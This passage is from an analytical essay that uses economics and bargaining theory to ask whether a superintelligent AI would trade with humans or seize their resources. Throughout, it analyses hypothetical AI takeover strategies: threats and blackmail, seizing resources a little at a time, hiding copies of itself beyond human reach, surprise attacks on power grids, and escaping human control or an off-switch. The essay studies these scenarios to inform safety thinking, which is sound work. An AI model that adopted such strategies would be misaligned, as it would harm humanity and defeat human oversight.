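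A shortage of chips also makes some kinds of seizure less attractive. In the example above, the AI could make goods worth 60 from humans' energy only if it had the chips to use that energy. If it didn't, and the energy was worth only 5 to it, it would do better to leave the energy alone and gain 8 from trade. But it would have more reason to seize chip factories and any chips that humans owned.

For now, compute is very scarce. According to *Economic impact of AI*, a page by the research organization Epoch AI, the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once using the most advanced models, far fewer than there are human workers. The same chips could run billions of agents using efficient open models.

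The shortage may not last. Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Two more years at that rate would cut the cost by a factor of 169. If the number of agents rose in proportion, those chips could run roughly 6 to 29 billion agents of today's quality. This projection is crude, since people may prefer to run better models rather than more copies of old ones, but it suggests that the present shortage is weak evidence about a world with superintelligence.

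Smith replies that cheaper AI doesn't undermine his argument, because a richer society will find more valuable uses for compute and so raise its opportunity cost. That could happen, but the opportunity cost would have to rise fast enough. In his example, an hour of a human doctor's work replaces a fifth of a unit of compute, which would be worth $400 in engineering, so hiring the doctor at $200 makes sense. If AI doctors came to need 13 times less compute, the hour would replace compute worth only about $31. The doctor could keep earning $200 only if a unit of compute became worth at least $13,000 in engineering. If the same advance made AI engineers 13 times as productive, and demand for their work held up, a unit would be worth $26,000 and the doctor could still earn $200. If AI improved faster at medicine than at engineering, or if the valuable engineering problems ran out, the doctor's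 pay would fall.

He also doubts that energy will be the only limit on compute. The cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years, while energy prices have changed little, so something other than energy must be making chips expensive. This is good evidence about present-day manufacturing but weaker evidence about a superintelligence, which might find far cheaper ways to make chips.

When he republished the essay in 2026, Smith emphasized that he had called plentiful jobs possible, not certain, and said his argument could be taken as a case for laws limiting the land and energy that data centers use. Steve Newman had already objected to a similar step in the original essay. In *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, Newman points out that once governments have to stop AI from taking the resources humans live on, politics rather than economics is protecting people. Smith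 also assumes that humans own the AI and receive its profits, and he lists as a separate worry the possibility that AI will come to own its own means of production. Laws limiting data centers would not help against an AI strong enough to ignore them.

### What a human worker would earn

Even if a superintelligence has a use for human labor, it has no reason to pay a worker more than it would cost to do the job itself. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a billionaire buying a cookie. The billionaire may get more than $77 of enjoyment from it, but he won't pay $77 if someone else sells the same cookie for less.

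In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo builds a model around this limit. His two main assumptions are that some finite amount of compute can do every kind of work, including physical work and therapy, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. Markets in the model are competitive, so workers and owners of compute each receive what they add to output.

Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which must expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. He suggests that producing energy, feeding people and advancing science may be bottlenecks, while arts and crafts, hospitality and design may be supplementary. He shows that compute is eventually used in every kind of bottleneck work. If AI did some kinds and humans did the others, AI's output would keep expanding while human output stayed fixed, and growth would stall until AI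 started doing the human jobs too. Humans may still do some bottleneck work alongside AI, and they may keep some supplementary work to themselves.

If AI is doing every kind of work, total output in the long run is

Y = A × (Q + C)

Here Q is the supply of compute, A is the output per unit of compute, and C is the compute needed to replace all human workers. A worker who would take 5 units of compute to replace earns 5A. Human labor still has value because it frees compute for other uses.

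Fortune (2026) reported Restrepo's view that much of today's work may never be automated because it isn't important enough. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because humans keep such supplementary jobs only while they earn less than it would cost to replace them with AI.

Restrepo finds that average wages end up higher than before AI could do all work but stop rising with output, so labor's share of national income falls toward zero. He cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations per second and that total compute might one day reach 10⁵⁴. At those figures, eight billion people would earn less than one part in 10²⁶ of total income.

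The formula also implies that the owners of compute would lose nothing if every worker disappeared. They would earn A × Q either way, because wages equal everything the workers add. In the peace condition, g would then be zero for a superintelligence that owned the compute. A superintelligence with no rival employers could pay workers less and keep the difference. But even if it paid them nothing, it would gain only A × C, which stays fixed while its own output grows.

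Barnett (2025) makes a bleaker forecast in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. He defines AGI as technology that can replace human workers in every task. He starts from a standard model in which output depends on labor, capital such as factories and roads, and technology. Adding AGI is like adding a huge number of workers, so each worker, human or artificial, adds less to output unless capital and technology keep up.

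In an invented example, suppose output is technology × labor^0.6 × capital^0.3 × land^0.1. The wage is what one more worker adds to output.

| What changes | Wage compared with before |
|---|---|
| Labor grows 1,000-fold | 6% |
| Labor and capital grow 1,000-fold | 50% |
| Labor and capital grow 1,000-fold, and technology doubles | 100% |
| Labor, capital and land all grow 1,000-fold | 100% |

AGI could speed up capital accumulation and technological progress, so Barnett thinks wages may well rise for many years. But he argues that technology cannot improve forever. Productivity growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, fixed inputs such as land and energy will push wages down again.

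If humans were the only workers, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because workers would die and labor would become scarce. AGI removes that floor, so wages could fall to the cost of running an AI, which may be less than the cost of feeding a person. Barnett guesses there is about a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. Comparative advantage doesn't rule this out, because the job in which a worker has a comparative advantage may still not pay enough to buy food.

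How soon pay falls to subsistence depends heavily on how much the fixed input matters. In the example, if pay starts at 20 times subsistence and technology has stopped improving, labor and capital must grow about ten-trillion-fold before pay falls that far. If land's exponent were 0.3 instead of 0.1, with the other exponents reduced to compensate, they would need to grow only about 22,000-fold.

Wages hold up in Restrepo's model because he assumes compute can grow without limit, while they collapse in Barnett's because he assumes something essential cannot grow. If land and energy eventually limit chip production, as seems likely, Barnett's assumption is the better guide to the very long run. Restrepo's may be a better guide to the period before those limits matter. Neither model includes theft, so people keep their land and savings even if their labor becomes almost worthless.

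### The cost of dealing with humans

Skeptics of trade with AI often point out that humans don't trade with ants. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin connect this comparison with Restrepo's model, since a superintelligence would have opportunity costs and so might find small, weak partners useful.

Katja Grace (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, argues that ants' weakness is not what keeps humans from trading with them. Ants could clean pipes, chase pests off crops or carry glue into cracks. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar, and she allows $5 to tempt them away from foraging. Human cleaners charge about $35 an hour. Judging by how fast meat ants strip a carcass, she estimates that a colony could move 70 grams of food a day, more than the crumbs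 she would expect on a small cafeteria's floor.

Grace argues that people don't trade with ants because they can't tell ants what they want done or promise to pay for it, and ants may lack the memory to keep an agreement. AI can talk to humans, so this obstacle would not apply. She adds that force is a poor substitute for most of this trade, since someone who kills the ants gets their crumbs but loses the cleaning they could do.

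Grace's figures are guesses, as she makes clear, but she is right that a weak party can have something to sell. Being able to communicate doesn't guarantee fair terms, however. People direct sheepdogs and reward them, but they also own the dogs and decide what they eat and whether they breed. Ants could be useful to us because they can get into places we can't reach, whereas a superintelligence could probably build a machine for almost any job. Grace accepts that humans will at some point be less useful to AI than ants could be to us if we could talk to them. She doubts only that this must happen as soon as AI becomes powerful.

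Newman doubts that hiring humans would be worth the trouble. An AI could take longer to explain a job to a person than to do it itself, and it would also have to find the right person and agree on a price. Jobs might change too quickly for people to retrain. Human workers could also waste other resources. If AI drives a delivery van more safely than a person does, an employer may prefer the AI even when the person works for free, because a crash could destroy the van and its cargo.

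Higher opportunity costs make this problem worse. If an AI's compute is too valuable to use for treating patients, it may also be too valuable to use for supervising human doctors. In the hotdog example, the Freedonia that works a thousand times faster saves 3.6 seconds by making the swap. If placing the order and checking the hotdogs takes it 5 seconds, it will stop trading, although Sylvania would still have saved five hours.

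Human firms could reduce these costs by supervising their own workers and delivering finished goods, so that the AI had to check only a sample. A superintelligence could also have simpler AIs that use little compute deal with humans. This may not help with office work, because an AI good enough to check a report may be able to write it. It is more promising for physical work, since a cheap AI might be able to inspect a repaired server while a robot that could repair it was still expensive.

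### What humans could sell besides labor

Human labor might keep some of its value for reasons unrelated to productivity. Salib and Goldstein suggest that AIs trained on human writing could come to prefer that humans do certain tasks, though they call this speculative. Humans could also offer to stay out of the way. Grace notes that even an unskilled creature can move when asked, which saves the stronger party the trouble of removing it. But if removing humans took little effort, the AI wouldn't offer much for their cooperation.

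Resources are a more obvious thing to sell. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to push wages down, possibly below subsistence, but to make most people much better off, because they also receive income from investments and other sources. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate labor, so they have a commercial interest in this view. Their argument is economically coherent, but people with no investments would need support from someone else, and investors would need the AI to respect their property.

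Selling resources can also make seizure less tempting. Suppose humans sell their 100 units of energy directly to the AI instead of using it to make goods. The AI can still turn the energy into goods worth 60. If it pays something worth 20, it gains 40 from the trade. Seizure would then gain it only 20 more than trade, compared with 52 more before. An AI that is certain to win prefers buying to seizing whenever the price is lower than the cost of seizure.

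If a superintelligence were far more capable than humans, it might need to give up very little to get resources from them through trade. It might produce a vaccine formula with almost no effort, and the formula could be worth a great deal to humans, so the AI might choose to trade even if seizing the resources would take only slightly more effort. But the capability gap would probably make seizure easier too, and trade would continue only while it took less from the AI than seizure would. Humans also couldn't trade the energy and farmland that keep them alive for a formula. The AI would have to supply food and power in return, which would use up some of the resources it wanted.

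Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that selling resources to an AI can keep the peace only until the resources have changed hands, and that peace then depends on human labor still being worth something. Leasing land or power stations would bring in income for longer, but each time rent came due, the AI could weigh paying it against seizing the property, and seizure may become easier as the AI grows stronger. The form of payment also matters, because shares in a company run by the AI are worth something only as long as the AI honors them, while humans who have learned to make a vaccine can keep making it as long as they have the means.

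## How a capability gap changes the odds and cost of force

The rent an AI would pay for human land depends partly on its chance of taking the land by force and the losses it would suffer in the attempt. Political scientists have long studied the same calculation for conflicts between states. In their standard model, a much stronger party can often get nearly everything it wants without fighting.

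### The bargaining range

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why rational leaders go to war when war destroys things both sides value. Suppose two sides are dividing a territory worth 1. If they fight, the winner takes all of it, and the stronger side wins with probability p. Fighting costs the stronger side c₁ and the weaker side c₂, whoever wins. War is therefore worth p − c₁ to the stronger side and 1 − p − c₂ to the weaker.

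Now suppose they agree to give the stronger side a share x and the weaker side the rest. The stronger side prefers this to war if x is more than p − c₁. The weaker side prefers it if 1 − x is more than 1 − p − c₂, which is the same as x being less than p + c₂. Both sides therefore prefer peace whenever

p − c₁ < x < p + c₂

This is the bargaining range, the set of peaceful divisions that both sides prefer to fighting. Its width is c₁ + c₂, so as long as fighting costs each side something, some peaceful division is better than war for both. In Fearon's example, two parties are splitting $100, and each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. Such a deal is possible because it saves the $40 they would otherwise spend on fighting.

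The result assumes that there is some true probability of victory, that neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake, and that the sides can divide the prize. Fearon finds indivisible prizes rare in practice, because the sides can usually compensate each other with money, take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families have done with construction contracts. He attributes wars mainly to private information about strength and to promises that nobody can rely on, for example when power is shifting.

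The model gives very different terms when the capability gap is wide.

| | Narrow gap | Wide gap |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger side's chance of winning | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| Cost of fighting to the stronger side | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Cost of fighting to the weaker side | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Least the stronger side will accept | 0.5 | 0.989 |
| Most the weaker side will concede | 0.7 | 1 |
| What the weaker side keeps | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.011 |

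A wide gap need not cause war, since there are still ways to divide the prize that both sides prefer to fighting. But in those divisions the weaker side keeps at most 1.1% of the prize and may keep nothing, because it would rather give up everything than fight a war it will almost certainly lose.

The most the weaker side can keep is (1 − p) + c₁, the stronger side's risk of defeat plus its cost of fighting. The weaker side's own suffering doesn't raise this maximum and only makes that side willing to accept less. Humans could therefore improve their terms by raising the AI's risk of defeat or its cost of fighting, but not by showing how terrible a war would be for humans.

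"Peace" here means only that nobody fights. It would include humans handing over 98.9% of everything because an AI threatened them, even though that would be seizure by blackmail.

### When the stronger party would demand more

The peace condition compares leaving humans alone with seizing what they have. Bargaining adds a third option, which is to threaten them. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the bargaining model to humans and AIs and includes the share that each side holds at the start. The stronger party can credibly threaten war only if war is worth more to it than the share it already has.

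With the wide gap in the table, an AI that held half of everything could use threats to get almost all of the rest. But an AI that held 1,000 units while humans held 1 would already have 99.9% of the total, more than the 98.9% that war is worth. Going to war would mean risking 1,000 units to win 1. So growth in the AI's holdings can protect humans even if the AI values every unit equally.

The protection is fragile, however. If the AI's chance of winning rose to 99.99% and its cost of fighting fell to 0.0001, war would be worth 99.98% of the total to it, and it would again gain by threatening humans. The calculation also assumes that the AI would lose everything if defeated. An AI that would lose only its bases on Earth and keep its mines in space would risk much less.

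Diminishing returns make the stronger side more cautious, but this effect shrinks as the gap widens. If the stronger side values a share x at √x, the smallest share it will accept falls from 0.5 to 0.25 in the narrow case, but only from 0.989 to 0.978 in the wide one.

A wide gap can also leave no peaceful division if the weaker side needs a minimum share to survive. Suppose humans need 2% of the prize to feed themselves, and the AI will concede no more than 1.1%. Accepting that share would mean starvation, so humans would do better to fight, even with a 1% chance of winning. Fearon's result fails here because people have reason to prefer a small chance of survival to none. Such an impasse is less likely when the prize is very large, since 1.1% of a solar system would feed everyone on Earth many times over.

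### What makes force expensive

A side that is almost certain to lose a war can still get tolerable terms if it can do enough damage. In Goldstein's model, war destroys a fraction d of the resources and the winner takes the rest, so war is worth p × (1 − d) to the stronger side, where p is its chance of winning. If p is 99% and war would destroy a fifth of the resources, war is worth 79.2% of the total to the stronger side, so the weaker side can keep up to 20.8% in a settlement.

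Salib and Goldstein give the example of an army that burns its own crops as it retreats. They argue that an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful before it could ignore such destruction. It would have to face almost no risk of defeat and have weapons that were cheap to make, deadly to people and harmless to everything else. The weapons would also have to work too quickly for humans to destroy anything out of spite. Even then, the AI would lose whatever it gained from trading with humans.

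They are probably right about what it would take for conflict to cost nothing, but humans would be in serious trouble long before that point. In the wide-gap example, the AI still has a 1% chance of losing and fighting still costs it something, yet humans keep almost nothing.

Force can also reduce what the weaker party produces afterward, which is why Thompson's patient AI taxes people instead of taking everything. Suppose taking everything brings in S at once but only s in each later period, while taxing brings in T every period. If the AI values each period at δ times the one before, it prefers taxing when

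δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T

If S is 100, T is 60 and s is 10, the AI will tax as long as δ is at least 0.44. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough, since it has no natural lifespan. But he assumes that s is smaller than T, which means people must be more useful to the AI as taxpayers than their resources would be without them. If the AI could remove the people and have its own machines produce 80 per period from the same mines, seizure would yield more than taxation in every period, however patient the AI was.

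In Thompson's last model, the AI has no long-term stake in humans. It has one chance to deal with them, and they know it will steal any surplus, so they produce only enough to live on. That leaves almost nothing worth stealing. An AI that wants zinc must then pay for it before people will make it. It does so if it is patient enough to wait for delivery, and otherwise it ignores them. He concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans cannot credibly threaten to punish the AI, they have nowhere to flee, and the AI is impatient.

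This is a reason to doubt that overwhelming strength always leads to plunder, but it holds only for things that nobody but people can or will make. Thompson observes that an AI can't steal zinc that nobody has mined, but the AI could still seize the mine.

### The paradox of power

So far p has been a given number. A contest success function calculates it from the effort each side puts into fighting. A common version is

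p = F₁ᵐ ÷ (F₁ᵐ + F₂ᵐ)

Here F₁ and F₂ are the two sides' fighting efforts, and m is the decisiveness of the conflict, or how strongly an advantage in effort turns into an advantage in results. A side that puts in twice its opponent's effort has a 59% chance of winning if m is 0.5, 67% if m is 1, and 94% if m is 4. The formula can instead give each side's share of the spoils, rather than its chance of winning all of them.

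*The Paradox of Power* (Hirshleifer, 1991) uses this kind of model to explain why poorer contenders often gain ground on richer ones. Each side divides its resources between producing and fighting. Everything the two sides produce goes into a common pool, and their fighting efforts determine how they share it. Heley (2022) sets out the equations in a short computer implementation with the same title.

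The poorer side has a strong reason to fight, because most of the pool comes from its opponent's work. In the simplest version, where the two sides' production is added together, each side's best fighting effort equals m times the pool times the other side's share. Both sides therefore make the same effort and split the pool equally. If one side fought harder, it would have the larger share, but under the formula the side with the larger share should make the smaller effort.

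This lasts until the richer side has more than (2 + m) ÷ m times as much as the poorer side, or three times as much if m is 1. Beyond that limit, the poorer side puts all its resources into fighting and still gets less than half, but it may be better off relative to its opponent than when it started. The next table shows what happens when the richer side starts with 8 units and the poorer side with 1.

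| Decisiveness (m) | Richer side's final income | Poorer side's final income | Final ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2 to 1 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 1.1 | 4.5 to 1 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 0.7 | 8 to 1 |
| 4 | 5.7 | 0.5 | 12 to 1 |

When m is 1, the poorer side ends up with twice what it could have produced on its own, and an 8-to-1 disadvantage shrinks to 2 to 1. The paradox disappears when m is 3, and the richer side extends its lead when m is 4. This agrees with Hirshleifer's conclusion that the richer side gains relative to the poorer only when conflict is decisive enough. In a related model of struggles between groups, *The paradox and non-paradox of power for groups* (2014) finds that one group goes extinct once conflict is decisive enough.

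Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, tested the model in 24 experiments with 279 people and found support for the paradox. This is decent evidence about people with unequal budgets, but we can't infer much from it about a contest in which one side is also far better at fighting.

A superintelligence might be able to choose how decisive the contest is. A long guerrilla war gives the weaker side many chances to make up for its lack of resources. A surprise attack that disabled every power grid at once could decide the conflict in an afternoon, so an AI confident of its lead would prefer that.

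The paradox also depends on the common pool. Poor contenders fight hard because they can win a share of what rich ones produce. If an AI's factories were on the Moon, out of human reach, humans would have only their own production to fight over and would lose most of their incentive to fight harder than the AI.

Finally, the formula treats a unit of effort as equally effective whichever side makes it. Suppose two sides have equal resources and m is 1, but each unit of the stronger side's effort does as much as 10,000 units of the weaker side's. As Hirshleifer would expect, the weaker side fights much harder, putting about 99% of its resources into fighting while the stronger side puts in about 1%. The weaker side still gets only about 1% of the pool. A superintelligence's advantage would probably come from more effective effort rather than more resources, at least at first, since it might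 be far better than humans at planning an attack even while it owned little.

### Whether superintelligence means high power

Goldstein limits his analysis to AIs with roughly human-level power. He argues that strategic models don't apply to humans who step on anthills, because the costs of conflict fall as the difference in power approaches its limit. Fearon's formula still holds in this case, but as p approaches 1 and c₁ approaches 0, the stronger side will accept nothing less than everything, which leaves nothing to bargain over.

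Salib and Goldstein divide AI systems into three levels of power. Humans can reliably control a low-power system, however much its goals conflict with theirs. A moderate-power system has some chance of escaping or ending human control but would take a real risk by trying. A high-power system could reliably overpower humanity whenever it chose. They expect moderate-power systems to be the most common in the short and medium term, and they think law can influence the behavior of those systems the most.

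They also argue that a superintelligence need not be high-power, because comparative advantage may keep humans valuable to it. This is a weak reason, since an AI could force useful people to work for it. Other reasons to doubt that superintelligence would bring high power are better, but all have limits.

An AI might depend on people to run its power stations, make its chips and repair its servers. If it won a war and then lost 30% of all resources because nobody was left to maintain them, a 99% chance of winning would make the war worth only about 69% of the total to the AI. Humans could then demand as much as 31% in a settlement. But this protection lasts only until robots can do the work, so the AI might wait.

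Humans could also retaliate by cutting off electricity, bombing data centers or, in the extreme, using nuclear weapons. The threat works only if they would carry it out. In Thompson's simplest model, people punish theft only when punishing it harms them less than the theft does. By that test, humans would clearly retaliate against attempted extermination, but they might not go to war over the loss of one mine. An AI could exploit this by seizing a little at a time. It could also make copies of itself in places that humans couldn't find or reach, until retaliation would hurt humans more than it hurt the AI.

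Rival AIs might do more to restrain an AI from attacking humans. Suppose that fighting humans would give a rival a 5% chance of defeating the AI and taking everything. In the wide-gap example, that would raise the largest share humans could keep from about 1% to about 6%. This helps only if the rivals have different interests. Salib and Goldstein note that millions of copies of one AI would act as a single decision-maker if they had identical goals and could coordinate. Even real rivals might prefer to divide humanity's holdings between them, as empires divided other people's land.

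The most lasting protection would be the kind of defense Drexler hopes for, which holds even when the attacker has far more resources. Under the contest success function, if an AI put 1,000 times as many resources into attack as humans put into defense, each unit of defense would have to offset 1,000 units of attack to give humans an even chance. For a 99% chance of holding out, each unit would have to offset 99,000 units if m were 1, but only about 3,200 if m were 4. More decisive conflict (a higher m) favors whichever side has the effective advantage, so it would help a weak party with good enough defenses.

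If the AI's budget then grew another thousandfold, the defense would have to become a thousand times more effective to keep the same odds. Lasting security therefore needs defenses that take far fewer resources to strengthen than attacks do. In encryption, for example, adding one bit to a secret key doubles the work of trying every possible key but adds almost none for the user. But an attacker who can't guess a key may still trick someone into revealing it, and nobody knows how to protect a city or a wheat field with as little effort as a message. A superintelligence might invent such defenses, but humans would then have to trust the AI that designed them.

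## Why bargaining can fail between capable agents

Two sides can go to war even when the bargaining range contains deals both would prefer. If they fight because they reason badly, a superintelligence should do better. But some causes of war could lead even perfect reasoners to fight, and greater intelligence removes only some of these causes.

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, part of a 2022 series with Sammy Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni, Clifton asks when highly capable AIs would enter conflicts that leave them all worse off than some alternative. He assumes each AI maximizes its expected utility. Such agents can still fight because they know things about themselves that their opponents don't, because they cannot make binding promises, or because each has committed itself to demands the other won't meet. Preferences such as spite make all these problems worse. Clifton believes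 the list is complete apart from a few implausible edge cases.

### Private information

Suppose humans and an AI are dividing 100 units. A strong AI would fight unless it got 80, while a weak one would settle for 60, and humans think the two are equally likely. Offering 80 avoids war but leaves humans with 20. Offering 60 leaves them with 40 if the AI is weak, but leads to a war worth 5 to them if it is strong. Offering 60 is therefore worth 22.5 on average, so humans do better with that offer, despite a 50% chance of war.

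If a strong AI could prove its strength, humans would offer it 80 and avoid the war. Once the strongest agents prove their strength, those that stay silent look weak, so the next strongest have a reason to prove theirs too.

An AI might have to reveal a secret weapon to prove its strength, and its opponent could then disable that weapon. Clifton suggests conditional disclosure, in which the opponent first binds itself not to exploit the secret. Or both agents could copy themselves, let the copies inspect each other, and receive only the information they need to reach a deal.

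Some obstacles would remain even for very capable AIs. An AI civilization's willingness to fight might depend on so many factors that a rival could discover it only by running resource-intensive simulations, and the rival might be unable to verify the information it received. Clifton also worries that early AIs might be able to start a destructive conflict before they could inspect one another, and that an AI that took the time to build a more transparent successor might fall behind its rivals.

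Goldstein expects humans and AIs to be especially bad at agreeing on who would win a war. Benchmark scores don't translate into chances of victory, and neither side has an earlier war of this kind to learn from. Trained systems can also behave unexpectedly in new situations. He thinks people used to obedient AI may be overconfident, and each side may have reason to bluff.

Disagreement about the odds of winning a war can leave no deal that both sides would accept. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake and the winner would take the rest. The AI puts its chance of winning at 80%, while humans put it at 50%. War then looks worth 64% of the total to the AI and 40% to humans, which adds up to more than there is to divide. If they agreed on the odds, the two figures would always add up to 80%, leaving room for a deal. A superintelligence might estimate the odds very accurately,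 but that wouldn't help if humans didn't believe its estimate.

Better information doesn't always bring peace. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted. He attributes many such wars to promises that nobody can rely on.

### Promises that do not bind

Powell's model of preventive war shows how two well-informed sides can fight because one of them is growing stronger. In an invented example of the same kind, a prize yields 1 unit per period for ten periods. Humans would have a 70% chance of winning a war against an AI now, but only a 10% chance from the next period on. The winner takes the rest of the prize, and each side loses the equivalent of a tenth of what is still at stake by fighting.

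| Course of events | Humans receive | AI receives |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack now | 6 | 2 |
| Humans wait, and the AI uses its new strength | At most 2.8 | At least 7.2 |
| The AI promises humans 7 units and keeps its word | 7 | 3 |

Attacking now is worth 7 − 1 = 6 to humans. If they wait, 9 units remain, and war would then be worth 8.1 − 0.9 = 7.2 to the AI. The AI will not accept less, so humans can expect at most 1.8 of the remaining units. Even if they keep everything from the first period, waiting is worth at most 2.8 to them.

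Both sides would prefer the deal in the last row to an immediate war. But the deal requires the AI to settle for 3 units later, when it could get 7.2 by fighting. Humans who foresee this will attack now, so the expected growth of the capability gap is enough to cause a war even if the AI has done nothing hostile and sincerely wants the deal.

Slower growth can prevent this, but it has to be much slower. If humans' chance of winning falls to 10% in equal steps over three periods, war is then worth 5.6 to the AI. That leaves humans with at most 4.4, so they still attack. If their chance falls evenly over all ten periods, war is never worth more than 2.8 to the AI, and a deal giving humans more than 6 can hold.

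The AI could also give humans something in advance. In the original example, a transfer worth more than 3.2 to humans would make waiting better than attacking, provided the AI could not take it back later. Useful knowledge might meet that condition, but land would not.

The example treats the AI's growth as something that simply happens. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro summarizes his work with Alexandre Debs, which argues that most large, rapid shifts in power between states come from deliberate military investment. If rivals can see the investment perfectly, the threat of a preventive war deters it and peace holds. By the same reasoning, humans who could watch an AI's growth and credibly threaten to stop it might never need to carry out the threat. Deterrence would be harder if the AI could improve itself in secret.

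Goldstein thinks AI is unusually likely to produce dangerous shifts in power. More data and computing power have improved performance fairly predictably, but some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew. AIs that improve AI could speed up progress further. Sudden jumps are especially dangerous because they leave the declining side little time to find allies or negotiate.

Some deals would shift power between the parties. Goldstein's examples are letting an AI improve itself and letting humans keep an off-switch. In one model that Powell discusses, the sides can avoid war if each concession only slightly changes their odds of winning one, but a large enough jump in those odds makes war certain. If war destroys a fifth of the prize and the parties are patient, the threshold is 25 percentage points. An effective off-switch could easily shift the odds by more than that.

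The same figure applies to surprise attacks. If striking first instead of second raises a side's chance of winning by more than 25 points, no division of the prize will make both sides willing to hold back. A superintelligence that could disable an enemy's defenses in seconds might gain that much by striking first, and it would have reason to fear a rival that could do the same.

Powell adds a cause of war that doesn't require a shift in power. Keeping a rival deterred takes resources every year, so a state may prefer to fight once and remove the threat. President Eisenhower considered this reasoning in 1953, when he wrote that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war. Similarly, a superintelligence might otherwise have to spend 2% of its income forever on guarding against humans. It would then gain from a war it was certain to win if the war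 cost less than 2% of the present value of that income.

Very capable AIs might avoid many of these problems when dealing with one another. Clifton suggests that they could jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. If both handed control to it, neither could then break the deal. But each would first have to check the successor's design, which humans might not be able to do.

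### When only one side can read the other

Clifton's proposals mainly concern AIs that can inspect one another. Inspection between a superintelligence and humans might work in only one direction. Clifton does not work out how this would affect bargaining, so any conclusion about it is an inference from his analysis.

A superintelligence that understood people well enough could see through their bluffs and predict which offers they would accept. It would be less likely to start a war by asking for too much, but it could also offer humans the least they would take. In the narrow-gap example from the previous section, humans could keep anywhere from 30% to 50% of the prize, and an AI that knew their limit could offer them only 30%.

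Humans would have much more trouble reading the AI. It could give them a copy of itself to inspect, but the copy would be little help if nobody understood how it worked. They would have the same problem with a successor AI built to honor a treaty. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that when each agent's promise depends on the others' promises, agents have to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical. Even if a superintelligence disclosed all of its code, people might still be unable to predict what it would do.

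In the preventive-attack example, humans who accept the AI's promise get 7 units if it keeps its word and at most 2.8 if it doesn't. Attacking is worth 6, so they should accept only if they are at least 76% sure the AI will keep its promise. An honest AI that could not convince them would be in the same position as a dishonest one. An AI's ability to bind itself might even leave humans worse off if it allowed AIs to make firm agreements with one another that humans could neither join nor check.

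Humans would need guarantees they could understand before relying on a superintelligence's promises. They might keep physical control of equipment the AI needed, or ask for payment in advance. They could also use weaker AIs as inspectors, if they had good reason to trust those AIs and the superintelligence couldn't fool them. Legal enforcement could also make the promises more believable, but only if the superintelligence couldn't ignore it.

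### Commitment races

The ability to make binding commitments can also cause conflict. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race toward each other, and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash. If both throw away their steering wheels at the same moment, neither can swerve and they crash.

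Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents who judge actions only by their consequences have an incentive to commit early, before thinking the matter through. Such agents will threaten others when they expect to benefit, and will give in to credible threats when resisting would be worse, so whoever commits first can gain a large advantage.

Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that both decide to punish bullying but define it differently. One treats a demand as bullying if it exceeds the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

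Suppose two AIs are dividing a prize worth 1, and neither gets anything if they fail to agree. The first AI values a share x at x, and the second values its share at the square root of that share. The Nash solution gives the first AI 66.7% of the prize, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the second 38.2%. If the first has committed to fight for the Nash solution and the second for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, they go to war because their demands exceed the prize by 4.9%.

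*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026) describes a similar failure. Two AIs each build a successor that must demand 60% of a resource, and neither can check what the other has done until it is too late. They could make their commitments revocable if their demands clash, but each may fear that the other would exploit this by demanding more. Clifton suggests a chain of backup commitments, so that if one set of demands clashes, the AIs try another bargaining procedure before fighting. This would reduce the danger, but agents would still sometimes have to commit without knowing what others had done.

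Kokotajlo thinks the pressure to commit early could act on an AI while it is still less capable and before it has thought carefully about bargaining, so becoming superintelligent later might not help it avoid the trap. He also expects AIs to be able to make far more rigid commitments than people can, perhaps by changing their own code. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) is more optimistic, but its author later added a note about a potentially fatal flaw. The revised claim is that the proposed solution could stop a small overlap between demands from escalating into disaster. The solution might therefore save the two AIs fighting over less than 5%, but the revised claim is much weaker than the post's title.

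Kokotajlo presents this argument as tentative. It is most worrying for AIs of similar strength, but humans could still be caught in a race with a superintelligence if each side committed itself to demands and the other didn't know about the commitment or didn't believe it.

Once fighting starts, the two sides may also fail to limit it. Human enemies can limit a war by observing shared boundaries, such as a river, the distinction between soldiers and civilians, or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. These boundaries are focal points, obvious places to stop that each side expects the other to recognize. Goldstein argues that many of them may be missing between humans and AIs, because an AI may have no civilians or cities that we could spare in return for it sparing ours. Its data centers may also be inside human cities. He suggests creating new focal points, for example by giving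 AIs a territory of their own.

### When better commitments make things worse

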